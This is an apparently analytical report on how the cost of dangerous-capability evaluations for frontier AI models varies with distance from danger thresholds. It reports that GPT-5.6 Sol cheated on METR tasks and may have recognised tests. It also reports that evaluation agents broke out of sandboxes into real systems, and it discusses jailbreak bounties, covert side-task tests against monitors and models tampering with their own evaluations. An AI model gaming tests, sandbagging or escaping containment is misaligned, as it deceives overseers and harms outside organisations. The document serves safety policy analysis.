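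The cost of evaluating a model at a fixed level of capability falls over time, so part of what seems to be the cost of capability is the cost of reaching that level first. A developer whose new model only matches last year's best would pay perhaps a fifth to a tenth as much to run the same test, and it could reuse tests that others had built for the earlier model.

The total cost is the price per run times the number of runs, which grows roughly with the inverse square of the margin. The next table uses two earlier examples, both with a threshold at 50 per cent success, and raises the price of $1.84 per attempt by one year's growth at the lowest and highest rates that Gundlach and colleagues found.

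| Margin | Attempts | At $1.84 each | After a 3-fold rise | After an 18-fold rise |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 40 points | 11 | $20 | $61 | $364 |
| 2 points | 6,760 | $12,400 | $37,000 | $224,000 |

A developer far from the threshold would barely notice either increase, but one close to it might. As prices rise, distance from the threshold therefore makes a larger absolute difference to the cost of evaluation.

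A wide margin also lets a developer test the model more cheaply. Terminal-Bench 2.0 tests how well a model does practical work by typing computer commands. Anthropic reports that Opus 4.6 scored 65.4 per cent on it at the highest effort setting and 55.1 per cent at the lowest, with the lowest using 40 per cent fewer output tokens. If a similar gap held on a dangerous task, a developer with a 30-point margin could test at low effort and add 15 points to the score to allow for the gap. With a five-point margin, the developer would have to pay to test at the highest setting, because attackers could use that setting too.

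### Models that cheat or recognise a test

More runs don't help if evaluators can't agree on what counts as a success. METR (2026) had this problem with OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol, which it detected cheating more often than any public model it had evaluated with the same scaffold. Cheating here means exploiting a bug in the test or using a method that the task forbids. On one task, the model hid exploits in its intermediate submissions to reveal the tests that would score it. On another, it extracted hidden source code that contained the expected answer.

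| How METR counts the cheating | 50% time horizon | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
| As failures, its standard method | 11.3 hours | 5 to 40 hours |
| Not at all, leaving those attempts out | 71 hours | 13 to 11,400 hours |
| As successes | Over 270 hours | None given |

METR considers none of these figures a robust measurement. Excluding the cheating attempts gives such a wide interval because it removes all the data for several of the most informative long tasks. Counting cheating as success raises the estimate for Sol by a factor of about 24 or more, compared with about 1.4 for GPT-5.1-Codex-Max roughly seven months earlier.

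To get a usable figure, an evaluator would have to close the loopholes, check the transcripts for cheating it had missed and rerun the affected tasks. It might also have to reword the instructions, since METR believes the wording affects how often models cheat. This work is needed because the model is good at finding loopholes and inclined to use them, which would be true wherever the danger threshold was set.

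Although the cheating spoiled the measurement, METR still concluded that Sol was below OpenAI's "Critical" threshold for AI self-improvement and would not fully automate AI research. It relied on other benchmark scores that OpenAI had shared and on the long-term trend, which suggested that the model was not far ahead of its contemporaries. If the threshold had been a time horizon of 40 hours, this indirect evidence would hardly have been enough, and METR would have needed to repair the test. This supports the claim that the cost of evaluation depends on distance from the threshold. But METR can only compare a model with its contemporaries if some of their abilities are known, so this kind of argument will weaken if the time horizons of all the leading models become this hard to measure.

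Checking whether a model recognizes tests and deliberately underperforms on them is a stronger example of a cost that matters even far from a threshold. METR saw substantial signs that Sol was reasoning about the evaluation environment. If a model can tell a test from real use and is sandbagging, it will appear to be far below the threshold even when it isn't, so the developer can't use that apparent margin as a reason to skip the check.

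The check itself can be demanding. METR was somewhat reassured that Sol's misbehaviour was fairly easy to see, since this suggests that OpenAI would also notice worse tendencies. It said it could become more concerned if later models misbehaved much less, because they might have learned to hide their misbehaviour. To find out whether they had, evaluators would need deep access to the developer's internal systems, which a traditional test before release doesn't provide. In its assessment of Opus 4.6, Anthropic ran tests, including biology questions from LAB-Bench, while trying to inhibit the model's internal representations of being evaluated.

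Developers don't need to do this for a model too weak to recognise a test. Once a model can recognise one, the developer incurs the cost however far the model is from the danger thresholds. Much of the work concerns the model as a whole, so a developer may be able to do it once and use the result in several fields.

### Keeping the model inside the test

Evaluators usually run agents in a sandbox, a set of computers cut off from other systems. A sandbox that contains a weak model may not contain a stronger one. In July 2026, agents in an OpenAI cyber evaluation broke into Hugging Face's systems. METR investigated and reported in August that the agents seemed mainly to be trying to understand how the test's scorer worked. An attempt to game a test can therefore become a security problem for other people. Anthropic disclosed in July that three of its models had breached real organisations during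 misconfigured evaluations, and at the end of August it announced that it had halted external cyber evaluations.

Better isolation takes engineers, separate equipment and monitoring. It can also make tests less realistic, because an agent without internet access can't do some of the things an attacker would ask of it. A halt also delays testing for any model in the queue, including one that would have been easy to clear.

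The cost of isolating a model during a test rises with its ability to attack computers, whichever ability the test is meant to measure. A model that is excellent at hacking needs a secure sandbox even when the task is to analyse biological data, and even if its developer has set the threshold for biology very high. A model that is good at biology but poor at hacking can be tested in a simpler sandbox.

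The cost of evaluation jumps once a model can break out of the existing sandbox, so a defender of the distance claim could argue, with some justification, that this ability is itself a danger threshold, even if no policy lists it. But the developer isn't paying to find out how close the model is to that threshold. It needs the stronger sandbox for as long as it tests models of this kind, even those clearly well past the threshold.

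### Models as evaluators

More capable models can also make evaluation cheaper, because they can write tasks, run tests and read transcripts. Since staff time is a large part of the cost, this could slow or even reverse the increase. Anthropic already used Opus 4.6 extensively to debug the software that tested it, analyse the results and fix problems under time pressure.

Anthropic also warned about letting a model help test itself. A misaligned model, meaning one with goals its developer didn't intend, could influence the software that measures its abilities, and a hurried team may accept code changes it doesn't fully understand. Anthropic thought the risk was not significant for Opus 4.6, because it considered its training methods unlikely to produce coherent, dangerous goals and had found no evidence of any. That reassurance depends on the model's goals, while an inability argument is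 supposed to hold whatever those goals are. A developer that lets a model help test itself therefore makes its inability argument depend partly on trust in the model.

The developer could use an older model instead, or have people review every change. The older model is likely to be less useful, and the reviews reduce the saving.

Chip design gives some idea of what to expect. According to Siemens EDA's *AI in Functional Verification* (2026), 82.8 per cent of those surveyed use AI in verification beyond trials and pilot projects, but only 9.0 per cent describe it as broadly integrated. Debugging is one of the leading uses, as it was at Anthropic. Yet verification still takes about half of project time. Siemens' *The 2026 Functional Verification Study* (2026) reports that only 5 per cent of respondents on custom-chip projects got a working design from the first manufacturing run, down from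 14.4 per cent in 2024. The survey doesn't establish a cause, but Siemens suggests that the amount engineers have to verify may have grown faster than their methods have improved, as chips come to depend more on software, safety and security. If so, automation could have saved a good deal of labour without reducing the total.

Chip engineers can also check a language model's output with simulators and other conventional tools. Zheng, Imperial and colleagues (2026), in *A Survey on LLM-Integrated Hardware Design Verification*, find that language models are most effective when checked this way, though a generated test can still satisfy the tools without capturing what the designers intended. AI evaluators usually have no such tool for dangerous abilities. A model can write a thousand plausible virology questions overnight, but experts still have to decide whether the answers show anything about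 the ability to make a weapon. People also have to do the timed tasks if the evaluator wants to measure human completion times rather than estimate them.

Automation probably saves the most when a model is far from a danger threshold. A developer can then tolerate some badly designed questions, because they are unlikely to change the result. Close to a threshold, a person has to check each question, and models are least able to take over that work. So automation might lower the overall cost of testing but raise the cost of testing near a threshold relative to testing far from one.

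### A base and a margin term

The earlier formula added a cost that depends on the margin to one that depends on capability. It still has two parts, but the second now needs a price that can rise with capability:

cost = g(C) + u(C) × f(T − C)

The base, g, covers work the developer must do at any margin, such as isolating the model, checking whether it recognises tests and making the test resistant to cheating. The function f is the amount of measurement needed for a rule-out, counted in attempts, timed tasks or hours of expert work, and u is the price of one unit. For simplicity, the formula combines these into a single quantity, although each has its own price. If u were constant, this would be the earlier formula.

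In the time-horizon table, both models have the same margin and the evaluator uses the same number of tasks, so f is the same and the whole 240-fold difference comes from u. This contradicts the strict version of the claim, that only the margin matters. A weaker version can still be right. For any one model, a developer pays much more where the margin is narrow than where it is wide, as long as the base doesn't make up most of the bill.

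To estimate the base, a developer could record what it spends on successive models in a field where all are far from the threshold. The margin term would then be small, and any increase in spending would come mostly from capability. The developer should spread the cost of one-off purchases over several models and note how much staff time automation saved. The price u is easier to track, because the developer needs to record only the tokens used per attempt and the hours people spend on each task. Gundlach and colleagues already ask evaluators to publish the price and resources behind their results.

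A developer could estimate f by comparing the same model's evaluation bills in two fields, but it needs at least two models to account for the difference in cost between the fields. Suppose both models are far from the threshold in chemistry, and the bill rises from $100,000 for the first to $150,000 for the second. In biology, only the second model is close to the threshold, and the bill rises from $200,000 to $700,000. If capability alone would also have raised the biology bill by 50%, to $300,000, the other $400,000 comes from the second model's smaller margin.

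The calculation assumes that capability affects both fields in the same proportion. Data from more models and more fields would help to test this. The developer would also have to write down its estimate of each margin, and the confidence it requires, before testing. Otherwise it might call a margin narrow because the evaluation had been expensive, or accept weaker evidence for the stronger model and count the lower cost as a saving.

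## What happens to the cost once a threshold is crossed

A developer whose model is near a danger threshold needs to know whether the model has crossed it and whether the model is safe to release. If the developer can show that the model is below the threshold, that answers both questions, because a model that can't do the harm is safe in that respect. If the model is above the threshold, the developer has to answer each question separately, and each has its own cost.

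Measuring a model's capability becomes cheap again once the model is well past the threshold, because a test then needs few attempts. The developer can also stop measuring and accept that the model may be dangerous. Showing that the model is safe doesn't become cheaper in the same way, because the developer must replace the inability argument with a safeguards argument. That requires building protections, testing them and maintaining them while the model is in use. In the formula, the measurement term u(C) × f(T − C) shrinks and a term for safeguards appears.

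### Classifying a model as a precaution

Developers often stop measuring before they know whether a model has crossed a threshold. A precautionary classification treats a model as past the threshold because nobody can show that it is below. Anthropic's 2025 policy required this whenever the company could not show that a model was far enough below the threshold.

Anthropic first used the rule for Claude Opus 4, in May 2025, at the lower of its two weapons thresholds. According to Anthropic's *Activating AI Safety Level 3 Protections* (2025), the previous model, Claude Sonnet 3.7, was far enough below that threshold, but the company expected later models to come close to it and began preparing the safeguards early. Opus 4 then did clearly better than Sonnet 3.7 on some proxy tasks, and some outside red-teamers found it qualitatively different from any model they had tested. One reason Anthropic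 gave for not settling whether Opus 4 had crossed the threshold was that a model's status takes longer to determine as the model approaches a threshold, which is close to the claim that cost depends on distance.

Anthropic described the stricter safeguards as a "precautionary, provisional action". It released a weaker model, Claude Sonnet 4, at the same time under the older standard because that model's abilities had improved less.

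The classification did not avoid most of the testing, because Anthropic had already put Opus 4 through automated tests, expert red-teaming and an uplift trial. It did avoid the extra work and delay of settling a borderline result. The $1.9 million laboratory trial, which started after Opus 4 was on sale and did not settle the question, gives an idea of how much work and time that can take.

Even a conclusive test might not have been worth the money. Suppose the safeguards cost $10 million a year to run, the model has an even chance of being below the threshold, and the next model will need the safeguards anyway in six months. A perfect test would save $2.5 million on average if it gave the result immediately, but a trial that takes a year would save nothing. Adopting safeguards as a precaution is therefore most attractive when models are improving quickly, since the developer would soon have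 to pay for them anyway.

Williams and Freund report in *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, a GovAI commentary, that Anthropic's February 2026 policy commits it to keep at least these protections, introduced as a provisional measure, for models at its chemical and biological thresholds.

OpenAI did the same for cyberattack in February 2026, when it launched GPT-5.3-Codex as its first model treated as "High" in cybersecurity, again as a precaution (*GPT-5.3-Codex System Card*, 2026). It therefore did not have to show that a model built to write software fell short of that level, but it did have to apply the level's safeguards. In August, Reuters reported in *OpenAI flags possible critical cybersecurity risk in upcoming model Astra* (2026) that the company said it could not rule out that the unreleased GPT-6 Astra had reached "Critical", the next level up. OpenAI also paused internal work on the model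 that did not meet strengthened controls, so the classification restricted its own work even before release.

Twenty-five days after that warning, on September 1, OpenAI named Astra its first Critical model in *Path to Astra* (2026). Nine months after releasing Opus 4, Anthropic still had no strong evidence that the biological risk was high. Cyber and biological evaluations probably differ because a developer can run a whole cyberattack on simulated computers but can't try out a pathogen. Confirming that a model has crossed a threshold is cheap only where someone can safely demonstrate the danger.

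OpenAI still had to make the model safe to release. According to Axios' *OpenAI to limit access to Astra's most powerful cyber tools* (2026), only a small group of testers would get the full cyber abilities, and the public version refuses advanced requests. Some paying customers would therefore be refused help with legitimate security work, a loss that doesn't appear in any testing budget.

### What the safeguards cost

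Anthropic has published more about the cost of its safeguards than about the cost of its evaluations, but it has not published a total. The main protection for Opus 4 is a set of classifiers, smaller AI models that check users' requests and the model's answers, and block a narrow range of dangerous material. The rest of the system deals with jailbreaks (prompts that get past such protections) and with theft of the weights, since a thief could run the model without any filters. The figures in the table come from the report on activating the standard and from Anthropic's *AI Safety Level 3 Deployment Safeguards Report* (2025).

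| Safeguard | One-off cost | Recurring cost | Published figure |
|---|---|---|---|
| Classifiers | Writing the rules, generating examples, training | Computing for every conversation, retraining, complaints from wrongly blocked users | "Moderate" extra computing |
| Red-teaming | Tests before launch | New tests when the classifiers change | Over 3,000 hours in one early study |
| Bug bounty | Setting the questions and the grading | Rewards for each jailbreak found | $1,500 to $26,000 |
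| Monitoring and repair | Building the tools | Staff, and contracts with firms that watch for leaked jailbreaks | 1 to 10 days for many fixes, weeks to months for deep flaws |
| Security | More than 100 new controls | Staff, audits, repeated attempts to break in | 5.2 per cent of employees |
| Restricted access | A vetting procedure | Checking each organisation that asks for an exemption | None |

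The recurring costs are probably the larger part. A developer pays for an evaluation once per model, but classifiers use computing every time someone uses the model, so their cost grows with sales. If a company spent $1 billion a year on running its models for customers and the classifiers added 5 per cent, they would cost $50 million a year, about 26 times as much as the laboratory trial. (Both figures are invented. Anthropic does not say what "moderate" means.)

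The bug bounty is cheap by comparison, because the company pays only for success. Anthropic calculates that a skilled person who takes 50 hours to find a good jailbreak and receives the top reward earns $520 an hour. Ten such rewards a year would cost $260,000.

Much of the security work protects all of a developer's models, and some of the staff would have been employed anyway. The developer can also adapt its classifiers for the next model instead of building new ones. Precautionary classification therefore costs the most the first time. After that, applying the existing protections to each new model may be cheaper than arguing that it doesn't need them.

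### Safeguards need a rule-out too

In a safeguards argument, the developer has to show that attackers can't get past the protections, rather than that the model lacks a dangerous capability. The search for jailbreaks, like elicitation, has no clear stopping point.

In the early study, 405 invited red-teamers spent an estimated 3,000-plus hours attacking a model behind a prototype of the classifiers. None found a universal jailbreak (one that works on most dangerous questions) that drew out as much detail as an unprotected model would give. With no successes in 3,000 hours, the developer can be 95 per cent confident only that similar people would succeed less than once in every 1,000 hours. If a thousand of them tried for ten hours each, there could still be up to ten successes. In a later public challenge on chemical weapons, which used a different version of the classifiers, four people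 succeeded in getting the model to answer all eight questions, after an average of 50 hours of work.

The successful jailbreaks gave less detailed answers than the unprotected model on seven of the eight questions, which suggests that getting past the filters may leave an attacker with a less capable model. But participants had reason to move on as soon as an answer passed, so the comparison probably exaggerates the loss.

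Anthropic also warns that neither exercise tested the classifiers it later used, which are smaller and may be less robust because it tuned them to block fewer legitimate requests. The earlier evidence becomes weaker with each such change and as attackers gain practice.

As with capability tests, the cost of a safeguards argument depends on how much confidence the developer requires. Anthropic's standard requires protections that are "robust to persistent attempts" at misuse, which the company interprets as putting significant obstacles in the most likely paths to harm. It rejected a stricter reading, in which safeguards would have to cover every path or work every time, partly because the costs would be out of proportion to the benefits. That choice is defensible, but it means that any comparison between the cost of a safeguards argument and the cost of a rule-out must also compare their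 standards of proof.

### Arguing safety without a finding on ability

For the AI research threshold, Anthropic's *Sabotage Risk Report* on Claude Opus 4.6 was meant to satisfy the policy without relying on "difficult and subjective assessments of model capabilities" such as the staff survey.

The report considers whether the model might, on its own initiative, tamper with the systems or decisions of an organisation that uses it and so make a later catastrophe more likely. For example, it might distort the results of safety research. Four claims replace the rule-out. The labels in the middle column are categories from Clymer and colleagues.

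| Claim about Opus 4.6 | Kind of argument | Main support |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic's training is unlikely to produce a model that consistently pursues dangerous goals | Trustworthiness | The record of Opus 4.5 in wide use, and the difficulty of producing such models on purpose |
| Tests found no sign of such goals | Trustworthiness | Simulated situations, study of the model's internals, monitoring of early use, outside testing |
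| The model could not have hidden such goals from the tests | Inability | Frequent enough mistakes on complex work, weak results when told to act covertly |
| It could not carry out ambitious harm under the existing safeguards | Inability and control | Limits on long-term planning and on reasoning that leaves no visible trace |

Anthropic does not consider any of the first three claims enough on its own to rule out dangerous goals. It applies the whole argument to eight ways sabotage could lead to catastrophe and concludes that the risk is "very low but not negligible".

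This took far more work than the survey, which took about two days of staff time. Interpretability researchers, who study what happens inside a model, spent several person-weeks on open-ended investigation, and staff spent tens of hours reading transcripts in key settings.

Half of the new argument is still about what the model can't do. The report was meant to make the survey unnecessary, but it quotes the survey to support its claim about long-term planning. The survey matters less here because Anthropic now has to show only that the model's limits and the safeguards together leave little risk, not which side of an exact threshold the model is on.

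There is also a new margin, between the model's score and the level that would cause concern. In one test, the model had to complete a hidden task while seeming to work only on another. It succeeded 18 per cent of the time when a monitor could see its reasoning. Anthropic says that a score above 60 per cent would clearly be a reason for concern. If a plan needed three such actions and they succeeded independently, it would work about 0.6 per cent of the time at the 18 per cent rate and 22 per cent of the time at the 60 per cent rate. But Anthropic does not call the result strong evidence. It had no human scores for comparison, and it had not trained the model for the task, so better elicitation might raise the score.

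The argument also goes out of date quickly. A wide margin on a biology test can also cover the next model if it is only slightly more capable. Evidence about a model's goals doesn't carry over as easily, because a modest amount of further training can change how the model behaves. Anthropic expects that almost any newly trained model it plans to use widely will need at least part of the assessment again, except for small patches that use less than 5 per cent of the original fine-tuning compute. Other triggers for reassessment include a gain in reasoning equal to three months of progress at the early 2025 rate, and a fivefold increase in the amount of one kind of training. None of these triggers depends on how far the model is from a danger threshold.

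Some of the writing can be reused. Anthropic's company-wide Risk Report from early 2026 has appendices on monitoring and security under the same headings. But Williams and Freund note that the new policy requires a Risk Report every three to six months, so this cost recurs even without a new model.

### The incentive not to declare a crossing

A developer that has to pay for safeguards has an incentive to conclude that its model doesn't need them. Williams and Freund report that Anthropic gave this as one reason for rewriting its policy. Under the old version, crossing a higher threshold would have required very costly protections or even a pause in development, so the company had an incentive not to declare that a model had crossed one. The public could then have been misled about the risk.

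This makes it harder to infer the cost of measurement from what developers spend near a threshold. A company won't spend $50 million to prove that $10 million in safeguards are unnecessary. It might if crossing the threshold meant a pause that would cost it billions, or it might save the money and accept weak evidence that its model is below the threshold. Spending on evaluation therefore depends on what crossing would cost the company as well as on how close the model is to the threshold.

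Anthropic's decisions are consistent with such an incentive. Its precautionary classification of Opus 4 came when the safeguards were nearly ready. It kept ruling out that its models had crossed the higher weapons threshold, for which the old policy required protection against theft by states. Anthropic has since turned that requirement into a recommendation for the whole industry. However, the models were also further from the higher threshold, which is enough to explain the decision for Opus 4 at least. Williams and Freund do not report that any particular finding was wrong.

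OpenAI's decision on Astra is a counterexample, since the company declared that Astra had crossed the threshold and accepted the restrictions. But the circumstances were unusual. OpenAI's agents had broken into Hugging Face in July, which would have made it hard to argue publicly that its models were not dangerous in this field.

Anthropic addressed this by reducing the consequences of crossing a threshold. Its new policy no longer implies a pause, and if a model reaches the threshold for automated research, the company commits to pursuing published but non-binding safety goals. This reduces the temptation to understate what a model can do, but it also removes much of the pressure to have protections ready in time. Williams and Freund accept this trade-off on balance because they prefer honesty about constraints to promises that a company won't keep. They add that a report of unacceptable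 risk will not cause the alarm that a pause would, and that Anthropic still largely assesses itself.

### Whether inability arguments failed on schedule

In February 2025, Transformer quoted Buck Shlegeris, whose organisation Redwood Research designs tests of safeguards, predicting that "inability arguments will fail over the next year". He was right about the lowest weapons threshold. Anthropic stopped relying on that argument for Opus 4 within three months, and by the end of 2025 OpenAI was treating GPT-5.1-Codex-Max as High in biology. OpenAI also treated GPT-5.3-Codex as High in cybersecurity, just as the year Shlegeris had predicted was ending.

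For other thresholds, it was still possible to argue that models fell short. In February 2026, Anthropic still ruled out, though only tenuously, that its models could act as an automated entry-level researcher. It also ruled out that they could substantially help a state weapons programme. Later that year, METR concluded that GPT-5.6 Sol did not have Critical ability in AI self-improvement.

The arguments also failed for a different reason than the article expected. Transformer predicted that developers would stop using them because models would become able to take dangerous actions. In biology, developers stopped because they could no longer prove that their models were safe, though they still didn't know whether the models were dangerous. The article's timing was about right for the thresholds nearest to the models of the day.

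The article also quoted Lawrence Chan of METR, who said the field was "not at all" ready for arguments based on countermeasures. Anthropic published such an argument three months later, so Chan was too pessimistic about whether a company could produce one. He may have been closer to the truth about its strength, because much of it depended on tests of earlier classifiers.

### What a developer must still rule out

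Arguments based on safeguards still depend on things the model can't do. Anthropic's filters for Opus 4 are strongest against attackers who need dozens of answers over weeks or months, and Anthropic concedes that they protect less well if a small amount of help is enough. A later model that could give a beginner everything they need in one short exchange would weaken the argument, even if the filters worked as well as before. In the sabotage case, Anthropic says that the limits of Opus 4.6 often matter indirectly, because they make Anthropic confident that simple monitoring will catch bad behaviour.

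The developer also has to show that the model has not crossed the next threshold up. Anthropic's 2025 *Responsible Scaling Policy* required a follow-up assessment when a model moved to stricter safeguards, to confirm that it did not need even stricter ones. The security standard for Opus 4 did not cover state attackers who specifically target the company, because Anthropic expected this assessment to find that the model added little to what such attackers could already do. The safeguards would be inadequate without this inability argument.

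When Anthropic declined to rule out the lower weapons threshold for Opus 4, it had to rule out the higher one in the same document. The measurement term in the formula therefore applies again, with a larger T, and its cost included the expert panels that assessed Mythos 5.1 sixteen months later.

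## The course of costs when models stay near thresholds

A developer that stops trying to show its models are below one danger threshold may find them already close to the next, in which case evaluation does not become cheap again. Whether its costs then keep rising or settle at a high level depends on how far apart the thresholds are, how many fields have them and how often the developer releases a model.

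### A simple cost model

Suppose a developer has to rule out dangerous abilities in four fields. In each field, the thresholds are a distance s apart, with an expensive zone of width w just below each one. A rule-out costs 1 unit when the model is outside the zone, where quick tests are enough, and 20 units when it is inside, where the developer needs experts or trials. These numbers are only illustrative and leave out the cost of safeguards.

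The jump from 1 unit to 20 reflects the usual advice to try cheap tests before expensive ones. *The science and practice of proportionality in AI risk evaluations* (Mougan, Morlock and colleagues, 2026) gives the same advice.

When every field is far from a threshold, a release costs 4 units. As models improve, they pass through one zone after another. If w is 30 per cent of s, each field is in its expensive zone for about 30 per cent of releases, and the average cost is

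4 × (0.7 × 1 + 0.3 × 20) = 26.8 units

The last column of the table assumes that the fields are independent, so being in the zone for one does not change the probability of being in the zone for the others.

| w ÷ s | Average cost of a release | Releases with at least one expensive field |
|---|---|---|
| Near 0 (every field far away) | 4 | 0% |
| 0.05 | 7.8 | 19% |
| 0.3 | 26.8 | 76% |
| 0.6 | 49.6 | 97% |
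| 1 (every field always in the zone) | 80 | 100% |

A developer can therefore be near at least one threshold at most releases, yet have an average evaluation cost of only about a third of the maximum. With w at 30 per cent of s, 24 per cent of releases cost 4 units to evaluate, 41 per cent cost 23, 26 per cent cost 42, and the remaining 8 per cent cost 61 or 80.

In practice, general improvements probably raise several abilities at once. If all four fields moved together, 70 per cent of releases would cost 4 units and 30 per cent would cost 80. The average would still be 26.8, but the developer would need enough experts and staff for the releases that cost 80.

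### Plateau or continued growth

If cost depends only on distance from the threshold, testing a release in this example costs at most 80 units. The cost rises as models approach their first thresholds. Once every field is in its expensive zone, a more capable model costs no more to test than its predecessor.

The total bill could still grow for reasons unrelated to capability. If a developer went from ten releases a year in four fields to sixteen in six, its maximum yearly bill would rise from 800 units to 1,920, even though each rule-out would cost the same. Adding thresholds within a field also raises the average bill, because models spend more time just below a threshold.

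Growth in the cost of each rule-out would be better evidence for the capability view. Suppose computing accounts for 2 of the 20 units each rule-out costs and triples in price every year, the lowest rate Gundlach and colleagues found for record-setting models. The maximum for a release would rise from 80 units to 96 after one year and 144 after two. Work the developer must do at any margin, such as building a stronger sandbox, would add to this. In the two-part formula, the computing increase would raise the price of measurement, and the additional work would raise the base.

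Faster progress can also raise costs by widening the expensive zone near each threshold, because a developer's margin has to cover the improvement it expects before the next assessment. Suppose the thresholds are a factor of ten apart in time horizon and the developer wants a margin that covers six months of progress. If the time horizon doubles every seven months, the margin takes up 26 per cent of the distance between thresholds on a logarithmic scale. If it doubles every four months, the margin takes up 45 per cent, and the average cost of a release rises from about 24 units to 38. This increase comes from proximity to thresholds, although it would appear in the accounts as a cost of rapid progress.

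The plateau depends on a series of closely spaced thresholds. If the thresholds are far apart, so that w is only 5 per cent of s, 81 per cent of releases cost 4 units and the rest cost at least 23. The developer's costs would then stay low, with occasional spikes.

A model may also pass the highest threshold in a field. The developer then has nothing left to rule out there and pays only for safeguards. OpenAI may already be in this position in cybersecurity, if it sets no level above "Critical", which GPT-6 Astra reached.

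Tests of intermediate difficulty would lower the maximum cost. Mougan and colleagues describe three ways to test whether a model can find and exploit software flaws. HonestCyberEval shows the model which lines of code contain the flaw, so the test is cheap and a failure is informative. BountyBench is closer to what security experts do but requires several connected systems. CyberGym covers a larger and more varied set of flaws and appears to be the most expensive. If a test like BountyBench could settle enough cases to cut the average cost inside the zone from 20 to 13 units, the maximum would fall from 80 to 52 units.

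### When a trial takes longer than the gap between releases

Near a threshold, a developer may not have time to get a rule-out, however much it pays. The example so far leaves out this limit. Anthropic released eleven models between April 7, when it published the system card for Mythos Preview, and November 9, the date of Fable 5.2 and Mythos 5.2 in its *Announcements*. This counts Fable and Mythos versions with the same number as one model, since they differ only in their safeguards. Goel reports in *Anthropic launches Fable 5.2 and Mythos 5.2 with faster AI capabilities* that Anthropic did its safety testing on the model underlying both 5.2 versions.

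The average gap was about three weeks. According to Anthropic's (2026) model summaries and the November announcement, five of the eleven models were at or beyond the company's previous frontier: Mythos Preview, Mythos 5, Mythos 5.1, Opus 5.5 and Mythos 5.2. Those five came an average of 54 days apart.

The laboratory trial with 153 beginners took eight weeks of sessions and more than a year of work in all. At its 2026 pace, Anthropic would release a new frontier model during the sessions and about seven over the whole project.

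With more money, a developer could keep a laboratory and staff ready, recruit participants in advance and run several trials at once, but it could not make beginners learn or cells grow any faster. If it held back each frontier model for eight weeks of sessions, it could overlap the trials and release models as often as before, but each model would come out at about the time its successor was ready.

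Competitors' releases make such a delay more expensive. TecAdmin's *November 2026 AI Models* (2026) lists GPT-6.2 Astra on November 17 and the last of Google's new Gemini 4 models on November 18. If Anthropic had started an eight-week trial on November 9, it would have released its model in January, well after both competitors. The 2025 trial included the leading model from each of the three companies. A similar trial would have had to replace every model within ten days.

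A late result can still apply to newer models if the tested model was far enough below the threshold. If the time horizon doubles every four months, a model from a year ago has about an eighth of the current model's time horizon. A year-old finding could therefore still show that the current model is below the threshold if the old model's time horizon was less than an eighth of the threshold. The time horizon measures mostly software work, so the factor in biology could be quite different. Slow trials are thus most useful to developers whose models are far below the threshold, who also need them least.

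Expert panels and 16-hour written exercises are short enough to fit between releases. If they don't show whether a model has crossed the threshold, the developer can delay the release, classify the model as over the threshold as a precaution, or accept weaker evidence. With either of the last two options, its spending could level off even as the cost of convincingly ruling out danger kept rising. A plateau in developers' spending would therefore be weak evidence that evaluation cost depends only on distance from the threshold.

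A regulator could give little weight to a company's objection that required tests take longer than its release cycle. Under European Union law, a required evaluation must be suitable for its purpose, no more burdensome than an equally effective alternative, and not clearly more burdensome than its benefits justify. When Mougan and colleagues discuss how to weigh the burden, they include how far a developer's constraints are "self-inflicted", and releasing a model every three weeks is a choice. They also say that reaching adequate confidence about the risk should count for a great deal, so the law is unlikely to exempt a developer from expensive tests once the cheap ones are saturated.

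### Comparing a new model with an old one

The cheapest way to assess a model near a threshold is to argue from a comparison with a more capable model, as Anthropic did for Claude Sonnet 5, released on June 30. Because Sonnet 5 did not advance the frontier, Anthropic used only automated tests of its biological abilities and did no expert red-teaming, uplift trials or dedicated chemical red-teaming. On AI research, Anthropic pointed out that Sonnet 5 did worse than Mythos 5 on every automated evaluation.

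A month earlier, Anthropic had made a similar argument for Opus 4.8. It found that the model's AI research abilities were between those of Opus 4.7 and Mythos Preview, so its earlier conclusion about automated research still applied. Anthropic still documented five examples in which Opus 4.8 fell short of human researchers, and checked the model against its trend in overall capability.

The part of the system card on the scaling policy is 36 pages long for Opus 4.8 and 18 for Sonnet 5. The discussion of AI research shrank from 14 pages to three. Page counts are a crude measure of effort, but they fit the idea that a comparison saves work.

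In the cost model, assessing all eleven of Anthropic's releases at the average cost of 26.8 units each would take 295 units. Fully assessing only the five frontier models and giving the other six quick comparisons at 4 units each would take 158, a saving of 46 per cent.

It is safe to infer that a model is below a threshold if a stronger model is below it, and that a model should be treated as past a threshold if a weaker model already is. Anthropic used the second inference for Sonnet 5's ability to help with known weapons, because it already treated the weaker Sonnet 4.6 as past that threshold. It wrote that, with safeguards in place, whether a model has crossed the threshold is "less load-bearing" for the assessment of risk.

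The argument becomes risky when a model is "comparable" to a cleared one, or slightly better. The table gives Anthropic's comparisons for the threshold on novel chemical and biological weapons.

| Model | Released in 2026 | Where Anthropic placed it |
|---|---|---|
| Sonnet 5 | June | Broadly comparable to Opus 4.8 |
| Opus 5 | July | Comparable to Mythos 5 on automated tests and slightly better on some, though other evidence put Mythos 5 ahead |
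| Mythos 5.1 | September | Modest gains over Mythos 5 and Opus 5 on automated tests, but experts found significant weaknesses |
| Opus 5.5 | September | Similar to Mythos 5.1, and experts found no improvement on its weaknesses |
| Sonnet 5.5 | September | Similar to or below Opus 5, well below Opus 5.5 |
| Haiku 5.5 | October | Above Sonnet 5, below Opus 5 |

Small steps like these can add up to crossing a threshold even if no single comparison is wrong. Suppose an expensive trial shows that a model scoring 35 per cent on a quick test is safe. The danger begins at 50 per cent, but the developer doesn't know that. Each new frontier model scores three points higher than the last, and the developer gives both models 300 attempts to test whether the new one is significantly better. This test would detect a three-point gain less than one time in five, so the developer would usually call the models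 comparable. After five releases, or about nine months at Anthropic's pace, the score would reach 50 per cent.

The developer could largely prevent this by comparing each new model with the one from the trial instead of its immediate predecessor. The same test would detect the full 15-point gain about 98 per cent of the time. The developer would also have to decide in advance how much total improvement the original trial can cover, and run another trial once models exceed that limit.

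Anthropic's 2025 policy had a rule of this kind, because it measured progress from the last fully assessed model. The current policy requires a new public analysis when a model is "significantly more capable" than any whose risks the company has already analysed publicly. If a short comparison in a system card counts as such an analysis, the reference point moves up with every release. Anthropic has limited this drift so far by bringing experts back for Mythos 5.1 and Opus 5.5. METR also tested both models for automated research, and its results agreed with Anthropic's finding that neither had reached that threshold.

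The threshold can also change during a chain of comparisons, as the novel weapons threshold did between the assessments of Opus 4.7 and Opus 4.8. Anthropic judged that its earlier arguments would still hold under the new wording, but it had gathered the supporting evidence with the old wording in mind.

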